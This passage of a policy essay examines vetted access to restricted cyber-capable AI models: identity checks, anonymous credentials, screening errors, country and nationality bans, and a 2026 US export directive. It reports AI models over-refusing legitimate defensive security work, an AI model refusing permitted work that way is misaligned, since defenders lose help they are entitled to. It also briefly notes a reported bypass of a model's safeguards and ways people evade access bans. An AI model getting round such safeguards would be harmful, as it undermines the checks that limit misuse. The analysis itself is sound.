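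Journalists may also need to hide an investigation from its subjects, and dissidents may need to hide their work from their own government. An identity check requires a dissident to submit a document issued by that government, and the contractor running the check may then query a national registry. Persona, one such contractor, does not tell the registry the reason for its query, but the query alone might attract attention.

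A person can be anonymous to the public without being anonymous to the developer. Bug-bounty platforms often credit researchers under a handle while holding the legal details needed to pay them. Vetted access could work the same way, which would protect researchers from companies and criminals who know them only through their publications. It wouldn't protect them from a breach or a court order, which may be the main dangers for someone whose safety depends on secrecy.

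### What a name is good for

Besides deterring some people, identification makes a ban harder to evade and gives investigators a starting point. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, so someone it has banned can't simply return with the same passport and a new email address. Whoever enforces this limit needs some record of each passport. They could store a code computed from the passport number with a secret key, instead of an image, and compare it with the codes of later applicants.

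South Korea's experience suggests caution about how much identity checks deter misuse. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The regulator found only a small fall in abusive comments. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the Nate and Cyworld websites, and the following year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. Identity checks might be a stronger deterrent to people who would use AI for hacking, since they risk prison and most rude commenters don't.

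Identity checks will deter misuse less if people can use someone else's identity. In August 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico announced the closure of a service that sold counterfeit licences for every US state, some for as little as nine dollars (*U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*). Passing a live face match costs more than buying an image of a licence. Checks on organisations have a similar weakness. A company that sold personal data to vetted clients told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that several fraudsters a month applied as business owners or executives, using skilfully forged papers.

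A borrowed identity is harder to detect than a stolen one. Suppose a thief pays an acquaintance with a clean record to apply, then takes over the laptop and security key. The application passes every check because the passport is real, the face matches, the selfie is live and the records match. Monitoring might still reveal the misuse, and police could then question the acquaintance. That makes the scheme riskier than using a stolen identity, which would lead police first to an innocent victim.

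Identity checks work best against people acting on impulse or alone, and less well against organised groups that can buy documents or recruit helpers. The checks are still useful, but honest applicants give up their privacy whether or not the checks stop anyone.

### Proving a status without giving a name

An anonymous credential would let the officer prove that she is a qualified tester without telling the developer who she is. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s. It could work like this:

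1. A professional association checks her name and qualifications.
2. Her phone creates a secret number. The association signs a credential that ties this number to the words "certified tester" and an expiry date, without seeing the number.
3. When she applies for access, her phone sends the developer a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds a valid credential but reveals nothing else about it.
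4. The developer checks the proof with the association's public key and admits her.
5. Her phone also computes an account number from her secret and the developer's name. The result is always the same, so she can't return under a new number after a ban. Another developer would see a different one.

A small example shows how someone can prove they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose the officer's secret is 7, and everyone knows that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The officer picks a random number, 5, and sends the developer 9, the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23. The developer replies with a random challenge, 3. The officer computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, divides it by 11 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps here, and sends the remainder, 4. The developer then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which is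 16 for both.

The random 5 hides the 7. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to only one of the eleven possible challenges, so a bluff would work one time in eleven. Real systems use numbers so large that a bluff would almost never work. In a full anonymous credential, the proof also covers the association's signature, and the developer never sees an identifying value like the 13.

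The credential proves that the user passed an examination, but she could still have bad intentions or lend her phone to somebody else. It also makes misuse harder to investigate. One developer can link all the requests under her account number, but if she split an attack between two developers, they couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same person, and neither could give the police her name. Some designs let a separate authority unmask a suspect, but hackers can then break into that authority and courts can order it to identify users. She can also lose her anonymity by paying with her own credit card or mentioning her hospital in a prompt.

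Some AI providers use parts of this approach. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for Apple devices, uses a related technique called blind signatures to confirm that a request is authorised without linking it to a user, though it doesn't vet people for access to dangerous capabilities. Persona offers to confirm a single attribute to a business without passing on the person's full identity, much as it does in OpenAI's age checks, but Persona still sees the information.

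OpenAI and Anthropic don't list anonymous credentials among the ways to qualify for vetted access, and both refuse digital licences. Google's Wallet app began using zero-knowledge proofs in 2025 to confirm a person's age from a digital ID, so the method already works outside the laboratory. McConvey (2026) noted in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for such credentials. Developers could first accept them in their lowest tiers, where analysing malicious software under a stable pseudonym poses less danger, and still require names from people who want to write exploits.

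## Who is turned away and how often screening errs

Vetting excludes people in two ways. Exclusion is formal when a developer's rules make someone ineligible, as when OpenAI and Anthropic limit individual applicants to the lowest tier. It is practical when someone can apply, and may even be accepted, but lacks the time, money or staff to use the model. A developer can end formal exclusion by changing a rule, but that won't help a hospital that has no staff to run the model.

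### Who can't get in

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates republished by eTrade for all. That number is down from just over a billion in 2017. Both companies ask individuals for a government photo ID, so these people cannot pass the first check. Few of them are likely to be looking for software flaws. But UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* notes that gaps in identification most affect women, rural communities and people with less education. The ID rule may therefore exclude defenders in the places that have the fewest of them.

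Independent researchers usually have an ID but no employer, and even those who pass every check get little help with offensive work. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten simulated attacks five times each. Without vetted access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, they interrupted 46 and the model completed four. The tier doesn't cover attacks, so these blocks aren't errors, but it formally excludes researchers who write exploits for a living.

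A small testing company without a recognised credential can fail at Anthropic for being less than a year old, however good its founders are.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software may apply for access, but many have no time to use it. Otto (2026) writes in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that AI-generated reports of flaws have overwhelmed maintainers so badly that some no longer accept them. A restricted model could help a maintainer sort the reports, but it could also find more flaws when the maintainer already can't keep up with the known ones.

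The way developers choose early users disadvantages public bodies in poorer countries. Most governments and central banks got no early access to Mythos, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, a summary of reporting by Rest of World. Anthropic favoured organisations whose code many others depend on, and a finance ministry that runs its own tax system has few outside users. The selected firms' repairs reach the ministry's web browsers but not its tax system. Rich countries have the same gap, since Project Glasswing doesn't cover software built specifically for the US government, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

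### Banks and authorities that wanted Mythos

In April, the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury summoned the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. JPMorgan Chase already had the model and Bank of America was testing it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). But the Treasury was still asking for access, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. The Federal Reserve went without the model for at least three months, and in July *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) could not establish whether the Fed had since received it.

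European banks waited longer for access to Mythos than they expected. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, asked in April that "all relevant institutions" get access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Reuters' sources said at the time that access was days or weeks away. In mid-May the banks still had no access, and Anthropic had instead agreed to brief the head of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported. In July the European Central Bank gave banks four months to plan for AI-enabled attacks, according to Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Large British banks still had no date for access that month. A Reuters report carried by Euronext says the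 few banks in Britain with the model were mainly the local operations of American lenders.

Users could also lose access abruptly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access to the model after a US order in June, while Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept an early version.

Some of those left out got access later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, though Anthropic declined to name the new ones. By July Anthropic had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States. Since October, businesses, universities, nonprofits and government bodies have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models. Many of them were therefore formally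 excluded for about six months.

The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* reports that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found in their systems. Banks without access to the model couldn't use it to check their own. Many banks run decades-old programs connected to modern ones, and FinDev Gateway (2026) notes that weaknesses tend to hide at those connections.

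### Organisations that can't use what they're offered

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, are slow to patch it and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication even for its lowest tier, so most of those businesses would have had to adopt it before applying. The requirement is sensible, since a thief could otherwise gain access to a powerful model with one stolen password, but it also makes the least protected organisations the least likely to qualify.

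Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose an attack on a small hospital costs $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, so nobody motivated by money would attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the hospital becomes profitable to attack even though nothing about it has changed. This is a forecast, and they don't measure how far attacks have shifted towards such targets, but it is a reason to worry most about organisations that have never thought of applying for access.

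Even if the hospital got access to Mythos, its officer would still face obstacles. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Hospitals and utilities also need their systems running all day, so they can't shut down equipment for every repair. A longer list of flaws could leave the officer worse off if she can't tell which few are urgent.

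### Errors in the identity check

Verification software can mistakenly reject applicants who have a valid document. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial products for such errors in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 3,991 participants photographed their ID and took a selfie for every product. The researchers counted an error when a product rejected a genuine person, whether because of a poor photograph, a failed document check, the liveness test or the face match.

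The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of people. Three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. To look for bias, the researchers calculated how far any group's rate could differ from a product's average by chance. One product wrongly rejected 15.8% of people on average, but its rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin were above 21.3%, the most that chance would explain. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants at an unusually low rate. The best product showed no significant difference between groups, so bias of this kind isn't inevitable.

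The study may understate the problem because it left out people who gave up partway. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, which makes smaller gaps hard to detect, and three more products came close to the limit for that group. The study may also overstate the problem, because participants didn't learn whether they had passed and so couldn't replace a blurred photograph and try again, as Anthropic's applicants can a limited number of times. The researchers concealed the products' names, so nobody can use these figures to judge Persona.

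### Why most refused applicants may be honest

Even an accurate screen refuses many honest people if malicious applicants are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious. A screen that catches 90% of them stops 9. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of the 9,990 honest applicants, it turns away about 500 honest people, or about 55 for each malicious one. Fewer than 2% of those refused are malicious, so a refusal alone is poor evidence that an applicant is malicious.

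The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Malicious people stopped | Honest people refused | Honest people refused for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 500 | 55.5 |
| 100 malicious applicants | 90 | 495 | 5.5 |
| 1 malicious applicant | 0.9 | 500 | 555.5 |
| Screen catches half of them | 5 | 500 | 99.9 |
| Screen refuses 1% of honest people | 9 | 100 | 11.1 |
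| Screen refuses 10.5% of honest people | 9 | 1,049 | 116.6 |

The last row uses the error rate of the best product in the government study. The number of malicious applicants matters most here and is the hardest to know. Screening may deter some criminals from applying, and the table doesn't count them.

Whether 55 wrongful refusals are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The screen is better than admitting everyone if the harm from 9 malicious users exceeds the loss from 500 refusals. If a refusal costs $2,000 in lost work, each malicious user would have to do more than about $111,000 of harm. If half of them would download an equally good open-weight model instead, the figure doubles to $222,000. An attack that shuts down a hospital could easily cost more than that. Help with reading malicious software probably couldn't lead to so much damage, so a developer should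 accept fewer wrongful refusals in its lowest tier than in its highest.

Refusing an applicant can also harm other people. If the screen turns away a hospital's security officer, the hospital's patients bear part of the risk from flaws she would have found. Comparing only the applicant's inconvenience with a misuse victim's loss therefore makes a strict screen look better than it is.

### Legitimate requests that models refuse

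People who never apply for vetting face a different kind of error when a model refuses harmless work. The best measurement is in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which examines 2,390 conversations from a contest where American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the conversations had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused or answered evasively in 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before anyone attacks.

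Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. More surprisingly, they refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of those without such a statement. Students may have mentioned permission mostly when a task sounded alarming, which would explain some of the gap. But when the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove those statements, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused some refusals. Attackers often pretend to have permission, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks.

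Newer models and classifiers may make these mistakes more or less often. The result about permission still supports vetting, because a developer can check a user's status, which a model can't verify from a typed sentence. Vetting worked well for the researcher who writes AppSec Santa, a one-person security newsletter. Claude refused to answer the researcher's question about a malicious program that searches for Claude users' login details. The researcher applied for vetted access at noon, was approved by 3:27 pm, and then got a full answer to the same question. However, this applicant could point to published research, which a beginner with equally good intentions would not have.

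Screening errors can also make people lose their whole account. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, an OpenAI user called tanwe reported losing their account after using ChatGPT to summarise and sort job applications. OpenAI moved the discussion to a private support ticket, so other users can't see whether the company agreed that it had made a mistake.

### What the developers publish

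Anthropic and OpenAI publish their entry conditions, but neither appears to have published how many people apply, how many it refuses and why, or how often it reverses a decision. They also don't report results by country, type of applicant or skin colour. OpenAI mentioned "thousands" of individuals when describing its plans for expansion, but the error rate couldn't be calculated from the number of people admitted.

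The company can't tell from refusals alone how many honest people it turned away either, because it doesn't know which of them were honest. It could estimate the share by having staff thoroughly investigate 200 refusals chosen at random. In the first example above, about 196 of those people would be honest. An outside auditor could repeat the check without publishing anyone's name, and the company could release the totals without helping attackers.

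### Reducing wrongful exclusion

A developer can give applicants full reasons when documents are missing or a technical check fails, but only a general category when it suspects deceit. Full reasons let applicants fix simple problems, such as a blurred photograph, but telling an attacker exactly which record aroused suspicion would help them build a better false identity. Anthropic published five general reasons for refusing organisations in October, so disclosing general categories is clearly possible.

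**Appeal.** Suppose everyone refused in the first example gets a second review that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. About 25 honest people would fail both reviews, instead of the 500 who failed the first, and the number of malicious people admitted would rise from 1 to 1.9. That is worthwhile unless one more attacker could do enormous harm. These figures hold only if the second review is independent. The same software checking the same worn passport will probably make the same mistake, so a person should look at different evidence, such as a colleague's confirmation or a record of reported flaws. Appeals also need staff. Anthropic's page on appeals against account suspensions, *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, warns of longer response times than normal.

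A university or foundation could sponsor researchers and maintainers who can't qualify alone. Anthropic already accepts universities and nonprofits as applicants and sets no default limit on users at its lowest tier. At the higher tiers, a sponsor could add only members of the team named in its application, and it would have to attest to their background checks and control their devices. Few foundations will do that for a volunteer they have never met. Sponsorship also favours people who know somebody at a university, so sponsors should publish their criteria and accept applications from strangers.

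A developer with limited staff could reserve a fifth of its reviews for defenders it has neglected, such as water utilities, rural hospitals and public bodies in poorer countries. This would help with formal exclusion and slow queues. It would do little for an organisation without security staff, and might give a powerful model to someone who can't protect it, so reserved places would have to come with engineers and money. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access for operators of critical infrastructure, and national laboratories to help build systems that suggest other protections when a repair is impractical. Hospitals in other countries would need their own governments to do the same.

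Anthropic is working with security companies to run Mythos inside products that hospitals and utilities already use, so that customers get its warnings and repairs without applying for access. In August the company also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, beginning with a few large grants. The credits pay for computing, but an overworked volunteer may need a paid colleague more. Protection that requires no application reaches the most people, including those without documents or any interest in AI, but somebody still has to install each repair. It also does nothing for independent researchers who want to use the model themselves.

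## Exclusion by country, nationality and ownership

Rules about countries exclude some people before they can be screened. A rule may depend on where a user is, where they live, their citizenship, or who owns their employer. Each kind of rule excludes a different group, though people tend to call all the rules "country bans".

An honest defender might be an Iranian citizen writing a doctorate on software security at a German university, or a US citizen in Ohio who protects the computers of a car-parts maker with a Chinese parent company.

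| The rule concerns | Iranian student in Germany | US citizen at a Chinese-owned firm |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Has access in Germany, loses it while visiting family in Tehran | Has access in Ohio, loses it on a work trip to Shanghai |
| Residence | Has access, even on a short visit to Iran | Has access |
| Citizenship | Has no access anywhere | Has access |
| Employer's ownership | Has access through her university | Has no access at work, but may hold a private account |

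Location is easier to check than residence, citizenship or ownership, since a developer can see roughly where a connection comes from. Checking residence or citizenship requires documents, and checking ownership may require tracing a chain of holding companies.

### The rules in force

OpenAI lists the countries and territories where customers may connect their own software to its models, and it may block accounts used elsewhere. It publishes no separate list of excluded places. The supported countries include Afghanistan, so inclusion evidently doesn't signal approval of a government. Google has a similar list for its Gemini models.

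Location rules also affect people who have moved or travelled. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. This could include a student abroad who still uses a bank card from home. In *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that travellers may have trouble logging in, sometimes even after they return.

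Sanctions law adds duties that a developer can't waive. US sanctions on Iran bar American companies from supplying most services to people who are in the country or ordinarily live there, with exceptions such as software for personal communication. The sanctions therefore generally don't apply to an Iranian who has settled in Germany. The US Treasury also keeps a list of sanctioned people and companies, and extends many of those sanctions to any firm in which they own half or more.

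Anthropic goes further than sanctions law requires. It already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported, but some got access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. If a Beijing company owns a Singapore holding company that owns 70% of the Ohio firm, the Ohio firm is barred. A firm with exactly 50% Chinese ownership falls below that threshold but could still be barred if its ownership puts it under Chinese control.

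The US government now applies a similar test to computing power. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the rule takes account of purpose as well as ownership. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, because they don't pose the same threat.

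### The June 2026 directive

In early June, the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which had just joined Project Glasswing. Anthropic complied at once. Officials were concerned about the operator's parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests. Yet the chipmaker SK hynix, another SK Group company, had received access in the same expansion. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that it earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there.

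On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. According to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes on 12 June to take both models down, without giving details of the threat.

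The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), the company shut off both models for everyone. By about ten that night, Americans had lost access to Fable too, although the directive didn't bar them.

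Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

A second letter on 26 June partly restored access to Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that it let more than 100 American institutions use the model without a licence, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. Access to Mythos now depended on a person's employer rather than their citizenship, so a Canadian could use it again at an approved American bank but not at a Canadian one. The letter did not cover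 Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, so the public still could not use it.

The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait for further talks before they could use Mythos 5.

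### How access inside the United States can count as an export

Export law applied to people in California through the rule on deemed exports. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, since an engineer who learns a secret design in an American laboratory can take that knowledge home.

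An employer normally needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's home country. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. An Indian citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British for this purpose. If someone's status is unclear, officials look at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

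Comparable rules apply abroad. If the German university lawfully holds controlled American technology, one exemption in BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* allows it to share the technology with a foreign researcher, provided US rules would allow an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Iranian student counts as Iranian while she has a temporary permit and as German once she becomes a permanent resident, even if her intentions haven't changed.

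The June directive departed from this system in two ways. Ordinary deemed-export rules vary by country, whereas the directive covered Britons as well as Iranians. It also treated using a model as an export, although someone who queries a hosted model receives an answer and not the model's parameters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the new position novel and cites a bill in Congress that would grant the department the power it seemed to assume it had.

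Employers also had to work out whom the directive covered. Mayer Brown describes it as applying to any "foreign person", which in export law excludes US permanent residents, while Anthropic referred to foreign nationals. A firm that checked only passports might have excluded more people than the law required. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advised companies to look for indirect use, such as an internal tool that passes a foreign contractor's requests to the model.

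### The government's case and its critics

According to White House adviser David Sacks in Fortune (2026), a trusted partner of both sides found the weakness, and the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused a fix. Officials also worried about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* noted that if the Chinese government had access to Mythos, it might try to copy the model.

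A government has good reason to act within hours if it believes a hostile intelligence service could soon use such a tool. Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos was dangerous. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a government eventually believes a company that describes its product "as a munition."

Many security specialists thought the danger was much smaller. More than 100 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Executives Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They added that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while China's models were only months behind. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and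 read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

Anthropic's tests support them. Several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable, and all eight that the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the test on public models.

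Even if the weakness was serious, excluding foreigners was a poor remedy, because an American thief could have used the same technique. Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence is a reason to exclude those countries, as Anthropic already did, or to improve checks on people acting for them. Neither concern explains why a British hospital should lose a tool that an American one could lawfully keep. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best models. The most likely explanation is that the government used export law because it was the fastest tool available, and export law classifies people by nationality.

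### Nationality as a proxy for danger

Most people acquire their citizenship at birth and can't easily change it. In "Aliens and Citizens" (1987), Joseph Carens compared citizenship of a rich democracy to feudal privilege, because both are inherited and greatly improve a person's prospects. An unchosen trait can still justify a restriction if it makes someone dangerous, as epilepsy does in Nozick's example of the driver. But citizenship doesn't itself cause harm, and is relevant only as evidence of what a person might do or be made to do.

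Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a million American users and a million foreign ones, including 20,000 citizens of a country that recruits spies abroad. One in 2,000 of those citizens would pass dangerous results to a hostile government, compared with one in 20,000 of all other users. Excluding the 20,000 stops 10 people and shuts out 1,999 honest users for each person stopped. Excluding all foreigners stops 59 people but shuts out about 17,000 honest users for each, and 50 Americans who would pass on dangerous results still have access. Nationality is therefore a worse proxy under the broader rule, though nearly everyone excluded under the narrow rule is also honest.

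The security case is stronger when it rests on compulsion, because it doesn't assume bad intentions. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Anthropic argues that companies under such control find it hard to resist, whatever their employees want. This reasoning applies better to firms than to individuals, since a company with its headquarters in China has assets and managers within the government's reach. An American with a factory in Shenzhen has more for Chinese officials to threaten than a Chinese citizen who settled in California long ago and may have nothing left in China. The Iranian student's parents in Tehran might expose her to pressure, but so might the parents of a German citizen born in Iran. Such ties are better evidence of exposure to pressure than a passport is, and BIS already examines them in doubtful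 cases.

An ownership rule also burdens the US citizen in Ohio less than a citizenship rule burdens the student. It isn't based on her character, and she can change jobs more easily than the student can change nationality. But the firm's American workers and customers lose some protection for their data. A trusted intermediary could reduce that loss by supplying finished repairs. SK Telecom's case shows why the threshold should be public. A firm can check whether it is more than 50% owned from an unsupported region, without having to guess whether officials will object to its sister companies' business ties to China.

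Some defenders of nationality rules appeal to a state's duties to its own citizens. Robert Goodin, in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988), traced these duties to duties that everyone owes to everyone. He argued that making each state responsible for its own citizens, like assigning each hospital patient to a doctor, gets the work done better. On this view, a government may put its own hospitals first when a developer can serve only a hundred organisations. It has a weaker case for excluding a foreign hospital when the developer has room for it and excluding it makes nobody safer.

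Cosmopolitans hold that people's claims count equally whatever their nationality. They can accept a ban that protects people everywhere, since a foreign intelligence service might attack hospitals in many countries, but they can't accept a calculation that counts American patients and ignores those in Munich or Tehran. They might add that Iranians have little say over the government whose conduct puts them under suspicion.

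The argument from compulsion also applies to the United States. In June, the US government compelled an American company to cut off US allies within hours, and Semafor reported that European officials resented their dependence on American decisions. A German hospital could distrust an American supplier for much the same reason Anthropic distrusts a Chinese customer. This gives allies a reason to want agreed rules, or models of their own, though it doesn't make the two governments equally dangerous.

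### Whether the bans keep anyone out

People in excluded countries can often get around location rules. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who use foreign phone numbers, foreign payment methods and virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from. Anthropic closes accounts it suspects, but a black market supplies new ones. Resellers known as "transfer stations" buy access abroad and sell it to customers in China.

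Reselling access weakens every kind of exclusion, because the account holder may meet the rules on location, citizenship and ownership while people unknown to the developer send the requests. If the developer closes the account, all of those people lose access through it, but the developer still doesn't know who they are.

Bans probably work best on companies that want to obey their contracts. In Mosk's study, disclosed flaws did not rise at the barred Chinese firms on a scale comparable to the rise at firms with Mythos, which suggests that exclusion can hold back legitimate defenders. A spy agency is better able to evade a ban because it has money, false identities and no contract to protect. A ban may still slow it down and make heavy use more expensive, but no one has measured this effect well.

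The excluded countries also have alternatives. Chinese developers make GLM-5.3 and the Kimi models, and anyone in Iran or Russia with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without an account. A ban can therefore delay a hostile government only until comparable capabilities become available elsewhere. According to Anthropic's tests, a ban on Fable could not have caused any delay on the tasks that prompted the directive.

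Nationality bans could even shorten the delay. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June directive would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. The controls ended too quickly to test his prediction, but a longer ban that covered a laboratory's own staff would give the excluded researchers a strong reason to work for competitors abroad.

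## Scientific freedom and the right to science

Access restrictions exclude some scientists, and international law recognises a right to take part in science and benefit from it. Suppose a virologist at a university in Nairobi is designing a vaccine, and the best available model won't answer her questions. Whether this violates her right depends on what the right covers and who has to respect it.

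### What the right covers and whom it binds

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty, and it binds the states that have ratified it. In Article 15, those states recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and undertake to respect the freedom that research needs.

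A committee of experts monitors the Covenant and explained Article 15 in the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). In its view, the article protects three things:

- Taking part in science, which includes amateurs as well as professionals. The English word "share" might suggest that everyone else merely receives what scientists produce, but the French, Spanish and Russian versions of Article 27 use "participate".
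- Benefiting from science, including vaccines, instruments and knowledge itself. States should ensure equal access, particularly to applications that people need for other rights, such as health.
- Freedom of research, which lets researchers choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and share results with the public wherever possible.

Article 4 of the Covenant allows states to limit these rights if the limits have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and are compatible with the nature of the right. The committee adds that a limit must be proportionate, so a state must choose the least restrictive measure that would work. It accepts that states may need to restrict products for safety, but a state that limits the content of research bears "a strict burden of justification". The committee's comment isn't itself binding. Mazibrada, Plozza and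 Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that its influence depends on whether states and courts regard it as legitimate.

The virologist can't use the Covenant to sue OpenAI or Anthropic, because the treaty binds states, not companies. The committee expects states to protect people's rights against companies, and Kenya has ratified the treaty, but Kenya has little power over an American developer's safety rules. The United States has that power, but it signed the Covenant in 1977 and never ratified it. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging countries to close gaps in access to safe AI and help poorer countries benefit from it. The resolution isn't binding, and it doesn't settle who should get a dangerous capability. For now, the right gives her a standard for criticising a refusal but probably no legal way to overturn it.

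### Freedom to inquire and access to a tool

A developer could argue that its refusal doesn't affect her freedom at all:

1. Freedom of inquiry means that nobody stops a researcher from asking a question, investigating it and publishing the answer.
2. A developer that refuses her its model prevents none of this.
3. The refusal therefore leaves her freedom intact.

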